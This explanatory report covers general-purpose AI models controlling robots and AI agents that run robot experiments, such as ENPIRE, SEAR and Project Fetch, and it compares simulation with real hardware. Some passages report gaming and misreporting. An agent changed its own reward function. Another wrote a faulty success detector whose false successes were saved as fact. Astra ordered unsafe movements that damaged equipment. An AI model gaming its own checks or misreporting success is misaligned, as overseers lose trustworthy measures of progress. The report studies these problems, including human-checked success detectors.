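Fitting a puzzle piece takes accuracy of a millimetre or two, whereas a block can land anywhere in a bowl. Once the piece touches the rim, a person would go by feel, and touch seems to help Astra too. Researchers at Tsinghua University gave it a few demonstrations and readings from touch sensors in the gripper, drawn as images. On a benchmark of tasks that depend on touch, its success rate rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and on pulling out a key it rose from 30% to 90%, according to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). This result counts against Brooks's argument that robots won't become dexterous until someone gathers touch data on a large scale, because Astra improved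 with only a few examples and nobody had trained it for the purpose.

The best evidence from physical robots comes from XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company. Its Ember-0 test has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each. XDOF can finish all 480 trials in a day by using six identical stations, and people label every failed grasp and collision. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% on the test. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

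Some of the gains were on tasks with difficult contact. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in 143 valid trials. Cloth and rope change shape whenever the robot touches them, so the model can't plan the whole movement in advance.

Both models controlled the same type of robot, so something other than the arms caused at least 21.6 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's failures. It is less certain that better general reasoning made the difference, because OpenAI had a robotics team and could have added robot data to the newer model's training.

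Zhang and colleagues abandoned their physical tests because Astra kept ordering unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. The researchers thought the model understood the tasks better than it executed them. Success rates from completed tests don't measure the damage a bad failure can cause, and failures in simulation cause none.

### Fifty commands a second

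Much of Astra's success depends on the arm being able to hold still while the model computes its next move, and on objects such as a block on a table staying in place in the meantime. In Nvidia's tests, each direct prediction took 18.56 seconds on average. XDOF measured 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 seconds for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Walking doesn't allow such pauses. One experimenter had Astra set the joint targets of a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, at 50 commands a second, a rate that suits an ordinary walking policy. At that rate a command is due every 20 milliseconds, so if each prediction took 10.1 seconds, about 500 commands would fall due while the model computed one. The robot walked only because the simulation stopped during every call. It took 250 calls to produce about five seconds of walking, which would take 42 minutes at 10.1 seconds per call.

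The model could send ten seconds' worth of commands in one go. The trouble is that it would have to predict everything that happens in those ten seconds, and errors in balance grow exponentially. Treat a standing humanoid as a rigid pole with its centre of mass one metre above the ankles. If it starts at rest with its centre of mass x₀ off balance and nothing corrects it, then after t seconds the offset is roughly

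x(t) = x₀ × cosh(t / 0.32)

where 0.32 seconds is the square root of the height divided by gravitational acceleration. An error of 1 cm becomes 11 cm after one second. After two seconds the formula gives more than two metres, by which time the robot is on the floor. A cup that starts to slip, or a person who steps in front of the arm, needs a response just as quickly.

The delay is falling. If it kept shrinking at the rate it did between the two versions of Astra, it would reach 20 milliseconds in about two and a half years, though two measurements can't establish a trend. Part of the delay may be easy to remove. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua, says that Astra reasons for about as long about a simple movement as about a complex one, so a model that spent less time reasoning about simple movements would be faster on the same chips. But Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so signals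 have to travel to a data centre and back, and that travel time matters when the total delay is only 20 milliseconds.

Many jobs need fewer than 50 decisions a second from the model itself, but still more than it can now provide. According to Huxiu, a BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part, which is enough for three predictions at 10.1 seconds each. Chen Boyuan, who founded a Chinese AI start-up, found that GPT-6 could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup.

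The cost is also high. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with different rates for input it has already stored. A token is a word or part of a word, and images count as tokens too. Each turn adds images and text to the history. Toropov paid about $5 per episode. In a test led by the Chinese company SenseTime, Astra took more than four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder. The teleoperators in Zhou and colleagues' experiment took 31 seconds to remove a pen from a holder and uncap it, which costs about four cents at $5 an hour.

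### Pairing a slow model with a fast policy

Figure's Helix already pairs a slow model with a policy that runs 200 times a second, and a general-purpose model could fill the slow model's role. If it sets a new goal every ten seconds and a specialised policy issues 50 commands a second, the policy makes 500 adjustments between goals, each based on fresh sensor readings. The general-purpose model's delay then matters only when the goal has to change.

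How the two divide the work greatly affects the success rate. In the SenseTime-led study, Astra first gave a VLA subgoals to carry out on its own, and the pair succeeded in 5.83% of attempts. When the VLA instead proposed four possible movements and Astra vetted them before the robot moved, the rate rose to 25.83%, without new data or training. This is probably because a VLA can't follow subgoals unlike those in its training data, but can always carry out the movements it proposes.

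Galbot's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Astra moved the gripper into a good starting position and corrected π0.5 when it went for the wrong object, and π0.5 did the rest. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a subset of RoboDojo. Over 50 trials, they used 625 million tokens (12.5 million per trial), compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the arms alone. Supervision is not necessarily cheap, though. Nvidia's version, in which Astra checked a policy's moves, used about 11 million tokens and cost $17.72 per episode.

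In November, at the Conference on Robot Learning, Nvidia announced GR00T 2, a policy designed to work with such models (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). GR00T 2 is a world action model, a network that outputs movements and also predicts what the cameras will show next. In one demonstration, the robot sorts rubbish. Astra identifies the objects, works out where each belongs and marks up the image to guide the policy, and GR00T 2 moves the arms. In a chemistry demonstration, Astra monitors the work and steps in to correct it.

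ifeng's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) describes these demonstrations without giving success rates. It does report what Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, finds difficult: tasks in which a robot walks and handles objects for three to five minutes, in more than 20 steps. If each of 20 steps works 95% of the time and nothing corrects the failures, the whole task works 36% of the time. At 99% per step it would be 82%. A supervising model could help a great deal here, since it only has to notice a failed step and order another try, and a few seconds' delay seldom matters for that.

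### OpenAI's reorganisation and the roboticists' dispute

In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Fortune, 13 November), Shao (2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group, under Mark Chen, and its applied robotics and hardware staff into the organisation that builds its products. OpenAI had already booked a stand at that week's Conference on Robot Learning, but Shao found it empty.

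OpenAI says it is trying to speed up its robotics work, and it still plans to demonstrate a humanoid in 2027. At the start of the year, its researchers expected to build robot control on video-generation models such as Sora, which have to model how objects move to some extent. OpenAI told Fortune that Astra's performance had changed their minds. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University sees the change as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

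Merging a team saves money whether or not the technical argument for it is right, so the decision is weaker evidence for that argument than it looks. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has been closing side projects, including Sora. It also closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because robot data was scarce.

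Roboticists are divided over whether general-purpose models will take over robot control. In a survey of more than 100 researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference in Pittsburgh that autumn, about a third agreed with the investor Chen Zhe, who had told Chinese media that robotics research was over. The largest group expected general-purpose and specialised models to share the work. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks GPT-7 might solve robot control outright next year. Unitree sells robot bodies and would benefit greatly if another company supplied the AI to control them. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement.

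Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over everything, because it reacts slowly and a robot needs an onboard model in case its connection drops. Jia Peng, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, expects productive use to be another three to five years away.

Faster models would address Shen's first point and smaller models his second, but neither would address an objection from Russ Tedrake of MIT. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that he argues companies with robots on factory floors collect physical data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce. Astra's record partly supports him, since it is weakest on tasks where millimetres and contact matter, which is where such data should help most. The tongs and the T-shirt are evidence against him, because a new general-purpose model learned to handle both within two months,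 and any factory-floor data XDOF may have had played no known part in that.

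## AI agents that run robot experiments

The trials described so far tested whether an AI model can operate a robot, but Premise 2 requires AI to do the research that produces a better policy. In robotics, much of that research is routine work, such as resetting the scene after each attempt and recording whether the robot succeeded.

Earlier systems avoided the chores by basing revisions on simulation results rather than results from a real robot. In Eureka (2024), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated robot, trained a policy with it, read the training statistics and revised the reward. In DrEureka (2024), the model chose how to vary the simulator's physics so that the policy would work on a real robot.

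In June 2026, researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley moved the whole cycle onto physical robots. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) gave the work to coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and debug code with little supervision.

### How ENPIRE automates a trial

ENPIRE has two stages, and people take part mainly in the first. One of its tasks is to push pins into 4 mm holes in a box.

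1. The software confines the arms to a safe region. If an arm leaves it, the attempt counts as a failure and the scene resets.
2. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures. The agent writes a program that tells them apart and tests it on the recordings. For the pins, the agent's check combined the alignment in the camera image, the height of the hand and an estimate of force.
3. The agent writes a second program that puts the scene back, using existing tools for finding objects and planning paths. It returns the robot to the start of the hardest part, with a pin already held over a hole.
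4. People assess both programs and the agent corrects them. The programs are then fixed for the rest of the project.
5. In the second stage, the agent's goal is 50 successes in a row. It reads papers, picks an idea, edits the training code, trains a policy, runs it on the robot and studies the logs and video. Then it tries something else.

The agent should not be able to edit the success check, because it might then raise its score without improving the robot. The check also has to be hard to fool. A zip tie can look threaded from one angle when it isn't, so the agent's check for that task used two cameras.

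The hardware has to tolerate mistakes too. ENPIRE's grippers limit their own force, so a misaligned pin stalls the hand instead of breaking something.

ENPIRE's agents developed policies that succeeded 99% of the time at tasks including the pins, cutting a zip tie, and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a matching outline. Xiao and colleagues allow eight retries after the first try, so a policy that succeeded on only 40% of tries would also reach 99% if the tries were independent. They argue that recovering from a failed try is part of being reliable. That is reasonable for a pin, but less reasonable for something a failed try could break, such as a china cup.

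### What eight robots bought

ENPIRE has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, one graphics processor and its own agent. The agents start from the same training code and test different ideas. They share results through Git, a version-control system that programmers use to merge their changes, and copy whatever works.

In one run on the pins, the agents tried more than 70 ideas, and most of the progress came from a few of them. The best single change, a penalty that kept the policy close to recorded demonstrations during reinforcement learning, added 10.8 percentage points, while changing the batch size added 0.9.

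More robots did shorten the search, but by much less than the number of robots would suggest.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Speed-up | Total station time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 2.5x | 5 hours → 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | at least 2.25x | 1.5 hours → 5.3 hours |

On Push-T, eight times as much hardware produced a 2.5-fold gain, so each station contributed, on average, less than a third of what a robot working alone would. If the shortfall came entirely from work that could not be divided among the stations, adding more robots would not raise the gain much above threefold.

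Part of the reason is that each robot in Xiao and colleagues' study spent a smaller share of its time running experiments as the fleet grew. Even a lone robot sits idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model to respond. In a fleet of eight, each agent also has to read and summarise what the other seven have done. Token use per minute rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a working policy rose much faster than the time needed fell.

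Faster AI would reduce the time a robot sits idle while its agent computes, which partly supports the case for fast progress.

Noise in real trials was the harder problem. Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. All three solved Push-T in simulation by writing and refining a control program, and two reached 95% within about two hours, but two of the three failed on the real robot. A simulator gives nearly the same result each time it runs the same program, while on a real table the friction and the arm's response vary between trials and between stations, so it is hard to tell whether the last edit helped.

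### Learning, or just trying more often

A rising success rate is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything, since an agent that keeps trying will sometimes get lucky and keep the version that worked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish learning from luck in *SEAR*, a study led by the company Luma AI. It covered 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, and its agents ran for a combined total of more than four years. The agents used code-as-policy in most of the study.

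The study tested for luck by comparing one long session with the best of three fresh attempts, each a third as long. A separate program graded the finished policies on starting positions the agent had never seen. The researchers also repeated most conditions three times for simulated tasks.

Whether one long session beat several short attempts depended on how soon a model first succeeded. On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes. It scored 48.5% with three 40-minute attempts and 46.9% with one two-hour session. Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes, and scored 6.4% with three short attempts and 30.1% with one long session. Gradually accumulating fixes within a session therefore helps when a task is hard for a model, but when the task is easy, retrying explains the result just as well.

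Agents could also keep a library of code and notes from earlier tasks. Where a model succeeded on 30 to 80% of attempts without a library, having one raised its success rate by 12 percentage points on average. The gain was 3 points below that range, where models saved little worth reusing, and about 1 point above it, where they had little room to improve.

The contents mattered more than whose experience it was. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the RoboLab tasks with four different starting points:

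| Library given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Success on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Written by Kimi K3 | 55.7% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 60.6% |

Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on whether the hand had grasped anything. The other models' libraries were evidently better, and it could use them immediately. This gives automated research an advantage over human laboratories. Once one robot has spent hours discovering a good way to pinch a banana, every other agent can copy the method without repeating the work.

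Agents can also pass on mistakes. In one simulated experiment with no external check on success, Opus 5 wrote its own success detector and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. In all three failures, nothing had moved. The detector then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved the detector's results as fact, and later sessions inherited them. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with an identical set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Having a human check the success detector, as ENPIRE does, seems well worth the effort.

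*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the Nvidia system that rewrites its program after each failure, adds a skill to its library only if a fresh agent can use it to repeat the original task successfully. It also logs every step of a program so that an agent can find the step that failed. In one household simulation, the robot could see a radio on a table but never reached it. The agent found from the log that the program kept choosing places to stand within about 20 cm of the table's edge, which collision avoidance ruled out. It wrote a routine that tried other angles, and saved it.

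ASPIRE's agents, using a library built on 90 simpler tasks, succeeded in 31% of attempts at longer tasks they had never practised, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. Nearly all of this work was in simulation. In a small study on a real two-armed robot, Lu and colleagues found that skills learned on a different, simulated arm reduced the effort needed to get a program working. The robot also solved a Rubik's Cube and became more efficient with practice.

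Several of these papers describe their systems as self-improving, and some describe them as recursively self-improving. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) reserves the second term for a robot whose experience also improves its method of improvement, so that each round is more effective than the last. It finds that few systems update their improvement procedure at all, and that fewer show a recursive gain from doing so. An inherited library is a step in that direction because it makes later tasks easier. But the language model that does the research stays the same throughout, so Selvaraj and Kuosmanen's objection that robotics has no self-feeding loop still mostly holds.

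### Practice and the test on real robots

In the physical part of SEAR, each agent could practice each task for up to 12 hours on a two-armed rig. It had to learn both to do the task and to reset the scene, and on four of the five tasks it could stop early after ten successes in a row. The researchers then froze its program and ran it once on each of ten scenes arranged by an operator. They also had two of the models control the robot live, on five scenes per task.

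| Task | Fable 5.1, program | GPT-6 Astra, program | Fable 5.1, live | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70% | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push-T | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Stand a cup upright | 70% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Stack blocks (height, out of ten) | 71% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Spell "SEAR" with letter blocks | 40% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Overall | 70.2% | 41.4% | 66.4% | 88.0% |

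Claude Opus 5 scored 35.6% with written programs and did not take the live test.

Success in practice did not reliably predict success on the test. Six practice runs for written programs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of those programs then succeeded on all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded on only four. This happened because each agent set up its own practice scenes, which differed from the operator's. After Opus 5's resets, the T-shaped block needed a turn of more than 90 degrees in 10 of 64 practice starts, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Fable 5.1 never practised with a needed letter more than 48 cm from an arm, but two of the test scenes had one farther away.

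The same doubt applies to any system that resets its own scenes, including ENPIRE. Xiao and colleagues can at least have the reset program scatter the objects deliberately, and they did so over a wide range for the task of fitting a graphics card into a motherboard.

Most of the failures came from the software. Wang, Li and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed pieces of work and found that none was physically impossible. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit the agent had set for itself, often after a single mishap during practice. Fable 5.1, for example, had limited the arm's reach to 49 cm, although tilting the gripper 15 degrees would have extended it to 56 cm. A better researcher using the same arm would have questioned that limit.

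Live control more than doubled Astra's score compared with a written program. Astra observed the scene again before each command, and it corrected a mistake in at least 9 of its 25 test episodes. Fable 5.1 scored about the same either way because it wrote scripts even when it could have chosen each movement itself, and those scripts issued 99% of its practice commands. Live control was slower, with the median episode across the models tested taking 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes with a written program. A typical live Push-T episode took Astra 38 minutes. With only one practice run per model and five live scenes per task, the exact gap in scores could easily change.

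Gripper pads wore through during the long practice sessions, and objects got lost. Opus 5 knocked the S block off the table in the fourth hour of its spelling practice, the E in the sixth and the R in the ninth. A person could have picked up a block in a few seconds. The agent wrote in its notes that it could no longer complete the word, but it kept trying for 7.5 hours and 62 attempts.

The robots were executing attempts for only 34 to 42% of each session. If the agent had thought instantly but needed the same number of attempts, the sessions would have been 2.4 to 2.9 times shorter. A larger speedup would require fewer attempts, quicker attempts or more robots.

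One demonstration suggests that practice on real hardware can achieve a lot when the trials are quick. Fable 5.1 controlled an artificial hand with 22 joints and learned to type on a number pad. Within two and a half hours it was typing more than five keys a second, and it later typed the first hundred digits of π three times with one wrong digit in total. The agent could get many clear results in an afternoon because the pad stayed in one place and each keystroke took a fraction of a second, conditions that few household tasks share.

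SEAR also let an agent train a neural network, which is closer to what a robotics company does. Opus 5 collected recordings from its own programs and used them to fine-tune the VLA π0.5. On a standard set of 40 household tasks, the network and the programs each succeeded about 94% of the time. On RoboLab, whose slow simulator yielded far fewer recordings, the network scored 47% and the programs 68%. When the researchers moved the camera, the network still succeeded 69% of the time, while the programs fell to 9% because they converted pixels into positions using the camera's original location.

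### Slow tasks and small gains

*PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how long physical exploration can take. The agents worked on eight tasks with two Franka arms and had to calibrate the cameras and build the controllers themselves. A "researcher" agent chose the approach for each experiment, and an "engineer" agent wrote the code and ran the trials.

The first complete success took 1.5 hours for collecting blocks in a bowl and 45 hours for Push-T. In ENPIRE, a single robot needed about five hours to master Push-T, but its agents started with a working way to reset the task and check for success. Even after ten days, the agents never found a program that could plug in a network cable on its own. The programs alone failed in all four attempts, while the robot succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts when GPT-6 Astra made decisions between the programmed movements.

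The paper's headline 91.1% average success rate on physical tasks pools attempts made during development, across many versions of the code, so it doesn't describe any finished program. Its other headline figure, an 84.4% average on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, doesn't fit the paper's own breakdown, which gives 41.2% for generalisation, 74.0% for precision and 56.0% for long sequences. Even with perfect scores in the other two groups, the average of the five could not exceed 74.2%. That would still be far above Astra's score on RoboDojo under live control.

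Better evidence comes from how much the programs improved after they first worked. The time to stack and unstack five blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the success rate per cycle rose from 88.7% to 98.7% between two late stages of that work. The finished program took three minutes per cycle, including the reset, whereas an agent that wrote its code during the task took almost fourteen, mostly spent thinking. So an agent can do its slow, expensive reasoning once, during development, and leave behind a program that runs quickly without it.

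One experiment offers evidence on whether very capable AI could replace most robot trials with reasoning. Wang, Bi and colleagues added a third agent that reviewed each program before the robot ran it. The typical time between one trial's result and the next trial rose from 3.4 to 16.9 minutes. In 45 hours with the reviewer, the robot never got a disk onto a peg. After the researchers removed the reviewer, the robot succeeded within three hours of its first grasping test. The later phase could build on the earlier one, so the reviewer may not fully explain the earlier failure. Still, the reviews evidently helped less than the trials they displaced would have.

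More information from each trial helped in a simulated comparison in which agents revised their programs five times. Agents that were told little more than whether each attempt had succeeded reached 15.3%, while those that also had video and a record of the joint movements reached 54.2%. The comparison covered four tasks, with one development session for each kind of feedback on each task. An AI that learns more from each trial would need fewer trials, as the proponents expect.

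Agents also have to decide whether a new version is better than the old one, and this gets harder as policies improve. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, describes AgenticRobotics, which trains a policy, evaluates it and decides without supervision whether to keep the new version. To avoid being fooled by chance, it accepts a gain outright only if the gain exceeds a margin. When both versions succeed about half the time and each has had n trials, the margin is roughly

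1.5 × 1.96 × √(0.5 / n)

With 100 trials each, that comes to 21 percentage points. Accepting a gain of five points outright would take about 1,730 trials of each version, or 3,460 in all. XDOF's six stations, which run 480 trials a day, would need about a week. AgenticRobotics sends smaller gains to a second comparison on matched scenes, which can require fewer trials, but even a more intelligent agent needs enough trials to measure a noisy result precisely. Parallel robots help most here, because eight stations can run the same test eight times as fast as one.

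Yu tested the loop only in simulation, where it recovered from thousands of deliberately induced crashes without losing or repeating work. But it did not choose well among versions of the network. On the one training run that Yu examined, keeping the last version beat every rule based on measurement by 5.6 to 10.0 points. Yu claims that the operator can leave the loop unattended, but explicitly does not claim that it selects better versions than a human would.

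Scores are even harder to compare when the agent is allowed to change how they are calculated. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Claude run more than 70 simulated experiments to teach a four-legged robot to cross rough ground. The average reward rose about sixteenfold, from around 7 to 116, but the increase means little because Claude had changed the reward function. By the end, the robot followed its commanded speed closely and stayed upright throughout 97% of its runs, and Claude reproduced the best result five times.

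The most useful thing Claude did there was ordinary debugging. Runs kept freezing, and Claude tried smaller batches, different starting positions and other settings before working out that boxes and stair-like shapes in the terrain were causing the problem. It switched to smoother ground, which made the later experiments possible but also made the robot's task easier.

### How much faster people work

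The studies above provide little evidence of how an agent compares with people doing the same job. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is one of the few direct tests. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude Opus 4.1. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software, and finally autonomously.

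The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. The largest difference was in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong advice online, gave up on the easiest method, and needed a hint from the organisers, so the measured gap is, if anything, too small.

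Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported what happened when Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone. On the four comparable tasks that both teams had completed, the times were:

| | Time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

This is 38 times faster than unaided non-experts and 19 times faster than non-experts with the earlier model. The same model still couldn't do the last part. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but with too little control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did bring it back.

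The fast tasks were almost all computer work: finding the right interface, reading a camera, detecting a ball in an image. Claude failed when the robot had to touch something that rolled away and then adjust. Even a 38-fold speedup in the computer work would not shorten the physical part of each development cycle. Ilie and colleagues also point out that none of the tasks involved low-level control, such as training a policy to move the legs. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have since extended the work to a flying drone, with a benchmark that requires a model to find and follow a target.

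### What people still did

None of these studies automated all of robotics research. Some of the remaining human work, such as recording a few minutes of examples for ENPIRE, happens once per task, so it takes less human time per trial as the robots run more trials. Other work, such as replacing worn pads and retrieving lost blocks, recurs for as long as the robots run. ENPIRE describes its fleet as unattended but thanks five people for operating it.

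| Study | What people did |
|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Chose the tasks, built and operated eight stations, recorded successes and failures, assessed the reset and success checks |
| SEAR (physical tasks) | Chose the tasks, built the rig and its basic tools, arranged the test scenes, confirmed or corrected each verdict |
| PyRUA-REAL | Set the goals and the range of conditions, suggested a vision model that the agent had overlooked in simulation, sorted out a false contact signal, reviewed some steps of the cable task |
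| ASPIRE | Supplied the robot's programming tools, chose which simulated skills to try on the real robot |
| AgenticRobotics | Set the target and the evaluation; its design also leaves data collection on a real robot to people |
| Quadruped study | Chose the broad direction of each phase |
| Project Fetch, second phase | Plugged in the laptop, wrote the first prompt, approved commands and the move to each new task |

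## Simulation as a replacement for physical trials

A simulated trial takes only computing time. If simulated trials could replace physical ones, almost none of the development cycle would be physical, and robotics research could go nearly as fast as AI research.

### Training thousands of robots at once

A physics simulator tracks the position and velocity of every object and updates them in small time steps. At each step it calculates the torque from each motor, checks which shapes are touching, computes the forces between them and moves the objects accordingly. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) simulates a robot arm whose parts cost about $150. It computes the physics 240 times a second, and the policy can issue a command 30 times a second, so each command covers eight steps.

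A graphics processor running 4,096 robot simulations in parallel, each at real-time speed, produces 4,096 hours of practice every hour, or more than five months. Eight real robots working day and night would need more than five days to match the 1,024 hours it produces in fifteen minutes. Some simulators run faster than real time, but simulating rough ground, complicated contact and camera images slows them down.

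In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, then ran the policies on two models of real humanoid. With more computing power, they also trained a policy that enabled a real robot to perform a dance lasting more than two minutes. The 15 minutes covers only the training. Seo and colleagues describe development as a cycle in which engineers find errors in the simulator by running the policy on a real robot, correct them, and train again.

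The usual defence against such errors is domain randomisation. Instead of measuring the floor's friction exactly, developers give each simulated robot a floor with a different friction, drawn at random from a plausible range. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average reward over all the draws:

maximise E[reward(π, ξ)]

Here ξ stands for everything the developers vary. Seo and colleagues varied friction, body mass, the controller's stiffness and damping, and the delay between a command and the movement, and they pushed the robots every few seconds. If the real robot falls within those ranges, the policy has already trained on something similar. However, wide ranges slow learning and can make a policy too cautious or too forceful. For example, it may crack a delicate cup by gripping it as tightly as a slippery one requires.

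### Why walking transfers better than handwork

Legged robots have benefited most from training in simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) credits it with the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, but finds that work with dexterous hands lags because touch sensors and motors are hard to model.

A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, on ground that hardly deforms. Most of what moves is the robot itself, and its makers know its mass and shape. If a foot lands two centimetres off, the next step can usually correct it.

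A hand has to deal with objects whose properties nobody has measured. Suppose a two-fingered gripper lifts a 300-gram cup. Friction at the two fingertips has to support the cup's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction. At μ = 0.5 that is 2.9 newtons, and at μ = 0.3, perhaps because the cup is wet, it is 4.9. A policy that learned in simulation to press with 3.5 newtons will hold the dry cup and drop the wet one. Inserting a part is harder still to simulate. *ConCent* (2026) argues that measuring or randomising a few overall parameters often fails for such tasks, because success depends on exactly where and when the surfaces touch.

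*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) lists many other sources of error. To save computing time, simulators often treat contact as occurring at single points between rigid bodies, whereas real materials deform and their friction changes with speed. Simulators add simple random noise to sensor readings, but a real camera's errors depend on lighting, motion and temperature. Real motors respond late and heat up, gears loosen with wear, and a draining battery reduces the available torque. Policies can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for example by holding an object in a way that works only under its simplified physics.

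Simulators can model cloth, liquids and soft food. *VIRAL* (2025) describes the obstacle as the work of setting the stiffness of every garment and the damping of every cardboard box, which might cost more than collecting data from real robots. That estimate assumes people set these values.

### How large the gap is

Hickok tested five systems in simulation and on the real arm, with the same 45 arrangements of household objects. Four were VLAs trained only on simulated demonstrations. In the fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code and one of those VLAs did the grasping.

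| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

The simulator ranked all five correctly, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. But it overstated every success rate, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the robots knocked it out of place.

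Simulators can also underestimate real performance. The reconstructed scenes in *DREAM* (2026) mostly understated real success by 7 to 14 points. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without simulated data put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones. Policies may do best in the kind of environment they were trained in, so a simulated success rate isn't a safe upper or lower bound on real success without a check on hardware.

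For much research, ranking policies correctly matters more than predicting their exact performance, because a developer mainly wants to know which version is better. Simulators vary greatly in how well they preserve the real-world ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with 1,115 real trials of five VLAs. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was between 0.40 and 0.70. It rose to 0.875 in the best simulator after the researchers briefly trained the policies in it.

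Careful scene construction also helps simulated scores match real ones. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), scores from scenes with correctly scaled objects and hand-set physics differed from the real scores by 7.0 points on average, compared with 17.5 for scenes built with a default open-source method. The comparison covered only two policies and five tasks on one robot.

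Simulated results match real ones less closely when tasks require precision. In X2Real, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 on general tasks and 0.74 with three precision tasks included. Simulation can still predict success on tasks that involve contact. *Tacinf* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.998 for eight policies, most of which used touch, or 0.961 without the two that always failed. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 on tasks that included soft objects. Both used simulations matched to particular real objects, so they don't show how well a simulator can predict results in an unfamiliar kitchen.

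A high correlation is also easiest to get when the policies differ widely, and Hickok's real scores ranged from 16% to 64%. The simulator's overstatement varied by 22 points from one system to another, so it could easily reverse the ranking of two systems that were five points apart. The simulator probably overstates two versions of the same policy by similar amounts, which would make them easier to compare. Researchers most need help comparing versions, because a five-point gain can take thousands of physical trials to confirm.

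### Agents that build and correct simulators

If the labour of building simulations is the obstacle, AI agents are well suited to doing it, because a simulation is mostly code. Two AI systems, Hermes and Nemotron, planned the work for Nvidia's Microduck, a small robot that learns to walk over ramps and steps. GPT-6 Astra then used design software to make the ramps and obstacles and assembled them into training scenes. The robot practised in 4,096 simulations at once. ifeng describes the procedure but does not report the time saved or a success rate on the real robot.

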